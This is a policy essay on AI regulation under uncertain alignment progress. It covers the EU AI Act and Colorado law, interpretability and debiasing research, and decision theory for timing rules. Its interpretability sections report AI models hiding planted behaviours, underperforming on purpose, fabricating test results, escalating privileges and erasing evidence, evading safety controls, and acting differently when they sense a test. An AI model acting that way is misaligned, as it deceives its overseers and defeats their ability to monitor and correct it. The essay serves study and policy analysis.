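# Writing AI regulation that stays sensible whether or not alignment research succeeds

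## How a law comes to depend on a technical fix

Much AI regulation deals with risks that engineers are also trying to remove. Legislators have to write the rules before anyone knows how far the engineers will get, and a rule that makes sense if the research succeeds may not make sense if it fails. Legislators have long faced this problem in environmental and drug law, but it is fairly new in AI law.

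Alignment research is technical work to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. It is needed because developers train modern AI models instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and the resulting model can behave in ways that nobody asked for. Researchers respond by changing the training, testing for unwanted behaviour and building tools to monitor models in use.

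Interpretability is a set of methods for working out what a model represents and why it acts as it does by examining its internal workings. A developer can inspect every number in a model, but can't tell from billions of raw numbers why it behaves a certain way. Researchers therefore look for patterns of internal activity associated with a particular concept, then alter a pattern and see whether the output changes as they expected.

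Debiasing means reducing unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people. Engineers can rebalance the training data, penalise unequal results during training or adjust the cut-off scores afterwards. They first have to choose a measure of equal treatment, and the measures conflict. Suppose a lender's model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in each of two groups. If 70% of the first group would repay, the model approves 62% of that group (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30). If 50% of the second group would repay, it approves 50%. The model therefore treats the groups equally when measured by error rates but not when measured by approval rates.

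Any of these methods can serve as a technical fix, meaning it would remove or reveal a risk that a law otherwise has to manage.

### Two duties and what they assume

Legislators seldom mention interpretability, but they write duties that firms may be able to meet only if interpretability methods work. Under Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

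How much interpretability this right requires depends on how strictly courts read it. They have already interpreted a similar right in EU data protection law. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union announced that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computing step is enough. The Court pointed instead to an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A firm can provide this without examining the model's internals, by rerunning the application with a higher income and reporting whether the result changes. Explaining why the model gives income so much weight is harder, and for a large neural network an honest explanation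 needs interpretability.

A duty to avoid discrimination rests on a different assumption, that firms can measure and reduce bias. Article 10 of the AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" them. Measuring bias against an ethnic group usually means knowing who belongs to it, and EU law restricts the processing of such data, so the legislators had to add an exception. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the exception's latest form, Article 4a. Providers may process sensitive data where bias correction strictly requires it and other data would not be enough, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias.

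Colorado's legislators tried a broader duty. Their 2024 act required developers and deployers of AI to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it also required documentation, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reporting. The duty never took effect. The governor signed a replacement without it on 14 May 2026, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) recounts. State officials had worried about innovation and competition, and according to CFO Dive, Elon Musk's company xAI had sued, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. None of these objections was that debiasing had failed. The original duty relied on debiasing, whereas the replacement relies on transparency and consumer rights. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts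 Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that businesses will have to give consumers satisfactory explanations of AI-assisted decisions.

### Four ways the research can turn out

Before a law can rely on a method such as interpretability or debiasing, the method must exist, someone other than its maker must be able to show that it works, and firms must be able to afford it and actually use it. These conditions can be met at different times, so there is no single date when the method "succeeds".

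A working method and an agreed way to prove that it works can come years apart. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to its 2021 draft of the AI Act described the requirements for high-risk systems as "already state-of-the-art for many diligent operators". Twenty months later, the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) adjusted many of the same requirements, including those on data quality, to make them "more technically feasible". The Act now requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties, to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) attributes the delay to the technical standards, guidelines and assessment procedures, many of which are still unfinished.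 None of this shows that debiasing doesn't work, since even a firm with excellent methods would have lacked an agreed way to prove that they worked.

Sorting the outcomes by which condition fails gives four cases:

1. The fix works and can be verified. An outside examiner runs the test and gets the same answer as the developer.
2. The fix works but cannot be verified. The lender's explanations are accurate, but nobody outside can tell an accurate explanation from a plausible invention.
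3. The fix works only in part. It removes some of the bias, or covers small models and not large ones, or costs so much that only the biggest firms use it.
4. The fix fails.

The second and fourth cases are very different, but a regulator can hardly tell them apart, because in both a confident developer presents a method that the regulator has no means of checking. This causes much of the trouble with conditional rules. Different methods can also fall under different cases at the same time, and a single method can move from one case to another while a statute is in force.

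### Two errors and who pays for them

A legislator who guesses wrong about whether a technical fix will work can make two errors. One is to require something that cannot be done. This happens when the fix fails, when the law requires proof that nobody can give, or when a method works for only some firms but the duty applies to all of them.

The burden falls first on whoever holds the legal duty, who may not be able to do anything about the risk. ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, warned that if the AI Act left out the developers of general-purpose systems, the whole burden of compliance would fall on the businesses using them. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) took up the warning, adding that small firms and start-ups might find compliance technically impossible and that Europe's small businesses might lose access to the best systems.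 (The institute is an advocacy group and was arguing for duties on the developers, so it had reason to stress the point.) The burden passes to the rejected applicants the rule was meant to protect if firms comply only on paper, as some will, with a form letter that explains nothing, or if legislators postpone the duty, as the EU did in 2026.

The other error is to keep a requirement that is no longer needed. A law might require a loan officer to re-examine every automated refusal because, when it was passed, nobody could audit the model. If a cheap and reliable audit catches more mistakes than the officers do ten years later, the law will still require the officers. Lenders will pay for them and pass the expense on. The people who lose most will be those who could have borrowed if credit were cheaper, and they will probably never connect their situation with the old review requirement. Established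 lenders may not mind much, since new competitors will have to hire officers too.

People sue over a legal duty that is impossible to meet. An obsolete duty draws less complaint, and can therefore stay in force, because its expense is mostly spread across many people.

### The pacing problem and the rebuilding of the AI Act

Both errors matter more because legislators usually cannot correct them quickly. Technology changes faster than law, a difficulty known as the pacing problem. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) traces the argument to the legal scholar Gary Marchant, who in 2011 described "successive waves of technical change." Waiting does give legislators more information. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* points out that a technology's risks emerge only once it has spread, so early rules can be too strict or too weak. A commentary in Lawfare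 describes a choice between premature regulation and continued study, and considers premature regulation more damaging. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both Colorado acts, seems to have recognized this risk. "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," he told CBS News about the first one.

One common answer is to write the law in general terms, so that courts and regulators can apply it to new technology without amendment. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends durability and generality as old legal virtues and argues that rushing to regulate new technology is the greater danger. The AI Act is a fair test of this approach because its drafters tried hard to make it last. The Commission called its 2021 framework "future-proof" in its fundamental choices and wanted the definition of AI to be as technology-neutral as possible.

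The draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose. In the examples from Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), a system for screening job applicants could be high-risk and carry strict duties, while a spam filter would not. The Commission also reserved the power to add high-risk uses within areas the Act already named. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* traces this structure to EU product liability law, in which a product has a single, well-defined purpose. A general-purpose model has no such purpose, since customers can use the same model to write a poem or rank job applications. Lee and Chaudhry's *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* notes that the original proposal did not mention such models.

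According to Uuk, general-purpose AI was under discussion well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, though the usual account is that ChatGPT surprised the negotiators. The Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in a consultation in August 2021, and that November the Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested treating general-purpose AI separately. Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the provisions, but the documents support this account. The institute's paper of May 2022 already discusses the Slovenian article.

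In December 2022 the Council of the EU proposed a modest change to the AI Act that would apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, with the details left to a later implementing act. After ChatGPT made the subject urgent, Parliament proposed a larger change in June 2023, a tiered regime for the models themselves, and the institutions agreed on one that December. Every provider of a general-purpose model now has baseline duties such as technical documentation, with lighter ones for most open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, report serious incidents and secure them against attack. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in the top tier if its training compute exceeds 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission has to keep this threshold up to date, although the law was intended to be technology-neutral.

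The draft's broad definition of AI allowed for new techniques. It covered software that generates "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which easily includes a chatbot. But the draft sorted systems by "intended purpose", and general-purpose models did not fit its categories. A regulator could not have produced a sensible rule by reading that phrase either broadly or narrowly. A broad reading would have treated every general-purpose model as high-risk, even when it was used to write poems, and a narrow one would have left the whole burden with the small firm that used the model for hiring.

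Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, goes further, arguing that AI develops in ways legislators cannot foresee and that the late insertion of a chapter on general-purpose models proves it. The chronology does not quite support this, because people foresaw the problem fifteen months before ChatGPT. By luck, the bill was still open, so they could get it fixed. Once the Act was in force, even a fast-tracked amendment consisting largely of postponements and simplifications took eight months, and it arrived six days before the deadline it was meant to move.

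Very general duties last when they name a harm without classifying machines. A ban on discrimination, for example, applies to both a clerk and a neural network. Such duties also leave firms unsure how to comply, which was xAI's complaint in Colorado. Broad wording is useful, but it does not specify what anyone should do if a technical fix arrives or if none does.

Legislators have more specific devices for that. A performance standard sets the required result and leaves the method open, while a state-of-the-art clause ties the duty to the best methods available at the time. A technology-forcing rule sets a standard that existing technology cannot meet and gives firms a deadline to develop the means. A capability trigger starts a duty when a model or developer passes a threshold of ability, training compute or size. A safeguard trigger starts or ends a duty when officials find that a safeguard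 or compliance tool works. Provisional approval lets a firm go ahead on incomplete evidence if it promises to produce the rest. A sunset clause ends a law, duty or exemption on a set date unless legislators renew it, and a scheduled review requires someone to re-examine the rule. Most of these need a default, which is what the law does if nobody makes the finding, holds the review or passes the renewal.

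## How far interpretability and debiasing have come

Most of these devices depend on whether a technical fix works, so it matters how far the fixes have come by late 2026. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said the company aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years the field would have an "MRI for AI", a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models. He did not want legislators to require such scans yet, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

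Researchers have better tools now than they had in 2025, and Anthropic uses them before it releases models. But the tools still often miss flaws that somebody has hidden in a model on purpose.

### From a dictionary to plain English

Between reading a prompt and writing an answer, a language model works with long lists of numbers called activations, which interpretability tools try to translate. A leading tool until 2025 was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a few entries from a dictionary it has learned. A person or another AI model looks at the texts where an entry is most active and names it. One entry that Anthropic found stood for "genres of music that express discontent". Amodei reported over 30 million entries in one medium-sized model, and thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more.

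Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the dictionary could help detect harmful requests, including those that used unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safety training). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in 2025 that detectors built on the dictionary did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations. The team cut back its basic research on sparse autoencoders. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not make a better detector. He thought the result showed the limits of interpretability in general, rather than of sparse autoencoders in particular, because a simpler method had been good enough.

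Later results mostly support DeepMind's retreat. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) matched the tool with simpler methods on several tasks where it had looked promising. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, yet scored around 71% on the usual measure of success, the share of variation in the data that they reproduce. An official who certified the tool by that measure would have approved a version that missed over 90% of the features.

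In May 2026 Anthropic researchers published the natural language autoencoder, a tool that doesn't need a dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two models together, the first to describe an activation in English and the second to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

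However, training rewards reconstruction, and a description can help with that without accurately describing what the model is doing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that the first model could score well by copying the text that produced the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that researchers also grade the new tool by the share of variation it reproduces, the kind of score that had made sparse autoencoders look better than they were.

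### Searching for planted flaws

Blind audits are a harder test. Someone trains a flaw into a model, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four teams found a hidden tendency to exploit errors in the model's reward system. According to Amodei, some of them made good use of interpretability tools, but Marks, who helped run the exercise, later noted that an ordinary search through the training data also did well. In another 2025 exercise, auditors who could not look inside the models failed to identify the ones that underperformed on purpose.

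Human audits are slow, and the same auditors can't repeat one because they already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, then trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

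With only a chat window, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as raw text, outside its usual role as an assistant. This tool did not look inside the model. Tools that read or altered activations raised average success on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the tougher training against confession. One of these tools, which pushed a model's activations toward honesty, often made the model admit to faults it did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

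These figures may understate what auditors can do now. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and the study came out before the natural language autoencoder. But the figures may also overstate it, because real auditors don't know that there is a flaw to find, and flaws that researchers plant by narrow training may be easier to spot than flaws that arise on their own.

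Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test with the new tool on a single deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool beat agents without it, and could succeed without seeing the training data. According to the website Noqta, agents with the tool found the hidden motive 12 to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the alternatives. They still missed the motive in at least 85% of attempts.

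With a detection rate like that, a clean audit is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose one model in ten had such a motive and an audit caught it 15% of the time, with no false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance that the model had the motive would fall from 10% to about 8.6%. If the detection rate were 58%, it would fall to about 4.5%. A regulator could act on what such an audit finds, but could not rely on a clean audit to rule out a hidden motive.

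### Internal readings before release

Anthropic already uses the new tool in its assessments. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, a Claude-based investigator read transcripts that the company's monitoring had flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. It looked for places where the internal readings differed from what the model had written. Staff then reviewed the patterns it found.

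In one chat the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and reported that in its test runs the second version "wins decisively". The readings described the passage as invented, which anyone can confirm because the session had no tool for running code. In another case the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it, and behaved well. The readings at several points described the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading. This second kind of finding is more valuable because the model's behaviour did not reveal it, but that also leaves outsiders little to check it against. Anthropic concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern.

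Readings from other Claude models are consistent with this. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing report that the tool described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. *Section 4a*, an online summary of that model's April 2026 system card, notes that the readings regularly showed signs of concealment when the model's written reasoning showed none. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions, and that the company's analyses indicated the model was aware of breaking the rules.

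The readings also bear on how far anyone can trust ordinary testing. Noqta reports that during the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 the tool detected unspoken awareness of being tested in about 16% of tasks involving destructive code and 26% of prompts from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results overstate how well it behaves in real use. Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signals of this awareness and reported "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", chiefly cooperation with misuse, in an account that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The company adds that thinking about tests may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case real users would see the better behaviour too.

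### Where the readings fail

In November 2026 Bazzani and Mossing tested the tool on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They gave the model essays, blog posts and old books and asked it for the writer's native language, age or period. For almost every phrasing of the question, the model answered more accurately from the tool's descriptions of its activations than from the text. The tool had extracted information that the model had but could not report.

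The tool did less well at explaining mistakes. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option, then used the tool to judge whether the mark had caused the wrong answer. The tool's scores stopped improving early in training, and none of the refinements the researchers tried raised them. They also cite work in which several such tools were no better than the plain transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. A lender therefore does better to rerun the application when it needs the kind of explanation the EU's Court of Justice described.

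The descriptions also contain many false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by rewarding accuracy, but only in a short final phase, because using the reward for longer made the descriptions vague and heavily hedged. Describing every token (a word or part of a word) in a long transcript also takes too much compute, but this problem may be easier to solve. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that describing 5% of tokens was nearly as good as describing all of them on three of four datasets.

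### Debiasing a hiring model

Debiasing is easier to test than interpretability, because an examiner can change the name on a CV and see whether the decision changes. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) did this with real CVs from IT workers. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open models whose internals the researchers could edit.

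The simplest fix is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, and all four worked in a test with little context, as earlier studies had found. Then they added details that a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same instructions in place, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The gaps consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, and they persisted when the researchers removed diversity language from the company description.

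Asking the models for their reasons did not expose the bias. In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

The second fix changes the activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts about Black candidates and over texts about White candidates, and took the difference as a direction that stands for race. They did the same for gender. While the model was reading a CV, they moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

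v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the unit-length direction, v·u is how far v lies along u, b is the midpoint, and v′ is the edited activation. The edit changes only the part of v that lies along u.

It typically cut the gaps to under 1%, and always to under 2.5%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, which removing names would not have hidden. General ability, measured by a standard knowledge test, fell by less than half a percentage point for two of the open models and by 3.7 points for another.

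These results are good, but the tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and left out detailed job descriptions. The edit also needs access to activations, so an employer using a closed model can rewrite the prompt but must rely on the model's developer for any change inside the model. The failure of the instructions should worry anyone designing an official test, because a vendor could have honestly passed the bare version and sold a product that discriminated once a customer entered the company's name.

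### A conflict that research cannot remove

A model can pass the name-swapping test and still make more mistakes about one group than another. If the predicted outcome is more common in one group, some difference of this kind follows mathematically.

Take a model that flags loan applicants who are likely to default. Four quantities describe how it treats a group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who would default.
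- PPV is the model's precision, the share of flagged applicants who would really default.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of defaulters whom the model misses.
- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of good borrowers whom the model wrongly flags.

The first three fix the fourth:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Suppose the model has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups, and each group has 1,000 applicants. In the first group half would default, and the model flags 400 of those 500 defaulters. At a precision of 0.8, those 400 are four fifths of everyone flagged, so the model also flags 100 of the 500 good borrowers, or 20%. In the second group a fifth would default, and the model flags 160 of the 200 defaulters and 40 of the 800 good borrowers, or 5%. A good borrower in the first group is therefore four times as likely to be refused as one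 in the second.

The lender can equalise the false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but then precision or the false negative rate will differ. If a better model raises precision to 0.95 in both groups, the false positive rates fall to about 4.2% and 1.1%. Far fewer people are wrongly refused, but the ratio between the rates is still four to one because it depends only on the base rates. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the model never flags a good borrower.

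Engineers can't settle which inequality is acceptable. A law against algorithmic discrimination leaves that choice to firms and courts unless its drafters specify a measure of fairness.

### Whether alignment is on track

Interpretability and debiasing are only parts of alignment research, and in 2026 alignment researchers disagreed about how the wider field was progressing. Optimists can point to how current models behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combined several weaker arguments, such as experience with earlier models, to judge it "very unlikely" that its models had a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. In the September system card, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. Monitoring caught it evading safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked, always to finish a user's task.

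In the same card, however, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low". Mythos 5.1 was also among the best models the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. In October, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. In its April card for Mythos Preview, the company had written that it was alarmed to see the world heading for superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

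Most of these judgments come from a company assessing its own products. Fortune (2026), discussing an essay on AI risk that Amodei published in January, observed that Anthropic's safety work also makes its models more reliable and controllable, which business customers want. Fortune did not think Amodei was insincere. This commercial interest is a reason to discount the company's reassurances, and perhaps some of its warnings, but it hardly explains why the company would raise its own risk estimate.

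Forecasts about interpretability have a short and uneven record. DeepMind's tests found that sparse autoencoders do not give the complete and crisp account of a model that some had hoped for. Amodei expected examining internals to become a key part of testing the most capable models, and at Anthropic it largely has. The 2027 target of detecting most problems reliably looks likely to be missed, because getting there from 15% on one benchmark would take a very large jump in about a year. Still, a tool that Anthropic published only in May has already changed how the company audits models.

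Researchers also disagree about how much a partial success is worth. Marks argued in 2025 that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate versions should be useful already. The DeepMind team, though disappointed, also thought a decent approximation might be enough to detect deception. That seems right for a developer looking for leads. But a law that lifts a duty once a model has passed an examination of its internals needs much more, because it relies on the examination to catch any problem that exists.

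Interpretability works in part, which puts it closest to the third of the four cases. Some of its findings belong to the second case, because outsiders cannot inspect the internals of Anthropic's models to check them, and even with access they would often have no independent record of what the model was representing.

Debiasing is also nearest to the third case, but one part of it is close to the first. If the model is open and the question is whether changing a name changes the decision, engineers can remove most of the bias and an examiner can rerun the CVs to confirm it. Instructions in a prompt are closer to the fourth case, since they failed under realistic conditions. No debiasing method can equalise precision and both error rates when base rates differ, so a law that requires all three would be impossible to satisfy however the research turns out.

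## Whether to regulate now or wait: the decision theory

Since interpretability and debiasing only partly work, a legislator might reasonably want to wait a few years to see how they develop. Economists worked out how to calculate the value of waiting in the 1970s, although they were thinking about forests and wild land.

### What an open option is worth

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road later, but once they build it they can't get the forest back. Henry proved that the common shortcut of replacing the forest's uncertain future value with its average leads planners to choose the irreversible project too often, even if they aren't risk-averse. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed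 that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits and justify some restriction.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument as a choice over two periods. An owner can develop a piece of land now, or leave it wild and decide again in the second period, after learning what each use is worth. Call the second-period value of the wild land W and of the developed land D. The gain from being able to decide after learning is the option value:

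option value = E[max(W, D)] − max(E[W], E[D])

Here E means the average weighted by probability, and max means the larger of the two. The option value is never negative, because on average a choice made with more information is at least as good as one made with less.

Suppose the developed land will be worth 60 and the wild land either 100 or 0, with equal chances. Developing now yields 60, while committing now to keep the land wild yields 50 on average. An owner who waits until the wild land's value is known will keep it wild if it is worth 100 and develop it if it is worth 0, which yields 80 on average. The option value is therefore 20, and the owner should wait unless developing now would bring in more than 20 extra during the first period.

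Waiting has this value only if the owner learns something in the meantime. The OECD defines this kind of option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If the owner will know no more in the second period than in the first, the option value of 20 disappears. A legislator is in that position if a technical fix works but nobody can verify that it does, because waiting will not show whether to trust the developer.

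### Harms and rules can both become permanent

In Henry's example only the road is permanent. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that environmental policy usually involves two kinds of permanence. Pollution can do lasting damage because the government can't remove what has already built up, which favours acting early in case the damage turns out to be severe. But a power company required to install expensive filters can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to be mild, which favours waiting.

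A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) can't recall the copies. Rules can be hard to withdraw too. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act. The US Congress passed it in 1992 to regulate home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost immediately.

It is more useful to ask how much of a harm or a rule someone could undo, and how difficult and expensive that would be, than to ask whether it is permanent. In an absolute sense, either few things are permanent or everything is. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. For example, a borrower who was refused a loan because of a biased model can't get the lost years back, even if the lender later apologises and approves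 the loan.

Even for climate change, the case they have studied most, economists have not settled whether unrecoverable investment or irreversible environmental damage matters more. Pindyck's review describes work by Kolstad, and by Fisher and Narain, in which unrecoverable investment mattered more and justified a weaker early policy. Pindyck's own models give a similar result. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* presents a simple version from Pindyck (1998). Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act once the harm from pollution reaches a certain level. Uncertainty multiplies that level by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. If γ is 2, the government should wait until the harm is twice as high.

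But in that model the government commits to a permanent cut at a cost it can't recover, while a short delay adds only a little more pollution. AI rules may differ on both counts. A duty to report test results is cheap and fairly easy to repeal, and a single release of a dangerous model could do more lasting harm than a year's delay in cutting emissions. Pindyck also notes that the possibility of a catastrophe can justify acting earlier, but only if its likelihood rises strongly with the amount of pollution. For AI, the risk would have to rise strongly with each further release, and people disagree about whether it does.

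### A worked example

Suppose a legislator must regulate automated lending without knowing whether anyone will develop a reliable audit for bias. The losses below are invented, and they combine the harm to borrowers with the cost of the rule.

| Choice | Loss if the fix matures | Loss if the fix fails |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent strict rule | 40 | 10 |
| No rule | 0 | 100 |
| Revisable rule | 15 | 20 |

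The revisable rule starts strict, and officials relax it if a review finds that the fix works. This has a downside whether or not the fix works, because firms have to comply for a few years and the reviews take work.

One way to choose is by expected loss, which weights each loss by its probability. If p is the chance that the fix matures, the expected losses are:

- Permanent strict rule: 40p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 30p
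- No rule: 100(1 − p)
- Revisable rule: 15p + 20(1 − p) = 20 − 5p

The revisable rule beats the strict rule when p, the probability that alignment research succeeds, is above about 0.29, and beats having no rule when p is below about 0.84. An optimist who puts p at 0.8 and a pessimist who puts it at 0.3 should therefore both vote for the revisable rule, even if they still disagree about alignment research.

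Minimax regret is a way to choose without assigning probabilities. It picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between a choice's loss and the smallest loss possible in the same circumstances. If the fix matures, the best choice was no rule, so the strict rule has a regret of 40 and the revisable rule 15. If the fix fails, the best choice was the strict rule, with a loss of 10, so no rule has a regret of 90 and the revisable rule 10. The revisable rule is again the choice, because its largest regret is 15, compared with 40 for the strict rule and 90 for no rule.

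The example so far assumes that reviews work perfectly. Suppose the fix fails but officials wrongly decide that it works, or the rule expires because nobody renews it in time, and the revisable rule's loss rises from 20 to 60. It then has the lowest expected loss only if p is between about 0.67 and 0.73, and nobody can forecast interpretability that precisely. Even at 0.7 its expected loss is only slightly lower, at 28.5 against 30 for no rule and 31 for the strict rule. Its largest regret rises to 50, so the strict rule is now the minimax-regret choice.

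If the fix is as likely to work as to fail, the strict rule's expected loss is 25. The revisable rule's is 17.5 if the review is certain to catch a failed fix and 37.5 if it is certain to miss one. Real reviews will fall between these extremes, and the revisable rule beats the strict rule only if the review has more than a 62.5% chance of catching a failure. A legislator who spends far more time studying the prospects of the research than writing the review clause has probably divided the time badly.

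### Which method suits which decision

Expected loss is the natural method when the probabilities have some basis, such as an insurer's records. Nobody has such records for interpretability, but the calculation is still useful because it shows how wrong a forecast can be before the choice changes.

Minimax regret suits a one-off decision for which nobody can defend a probability. But it gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one, and its answer can depend on an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the revisable rule loses 45 if the fix fails. Its largest regret is then 35, compared with 40 for the strict rule, so minimax regret favors the revisable rule. Removing "no rule" from the list because it has no chance of passing raises the smallest available loss if the fix matures from 0 to 15. That lowers the strict rule's largest regret to 25, so minimax regret now favors the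 strict rule, although neither rule has changed.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed robust decision making for problems with many uncertainties and no agreed model. Analysts start with a proposed policy and run it through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, varying the odds, the costs and the quality of enforcement together. They look for the combinations in which the policy does badly, then revise it and test it again. They want a policy that does acceptably in most futures, even if another would have been better in any particular one.

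In the lending example, the analysts would find that the revisable rule does badly if the fix fails and nobody renews the rule. They might then change the default so that the rule stays in force until a review ends it. A missed review would then leave the strict rule in place, and the largest regret would be about 40 instead of 50. The change wouldn't help if officials held the review but made the wrong decision. The method takes far more work than making a small table, and it can't reveal a weakness in a future nobody thought to include.

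### Whether waiting brings any evidence

In the land example, the owner learns what the land is worth by waiting. Some evidence about AI also comes with waiting, as researchers publish new methods and others test them. But companies hold much of the evidence a legislator would need, and may never release it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search assistant announced in February 2023 that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining it. Firms may also avoid creating evidence, because lawyers commonly warn them that a written record of a danger can help an opponent in court.

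Waiting for such evidence helps a legislator only if the law makes firms produce it. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They argue that poor understanding of a risk can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner. Their 15 proposed measures include registering the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

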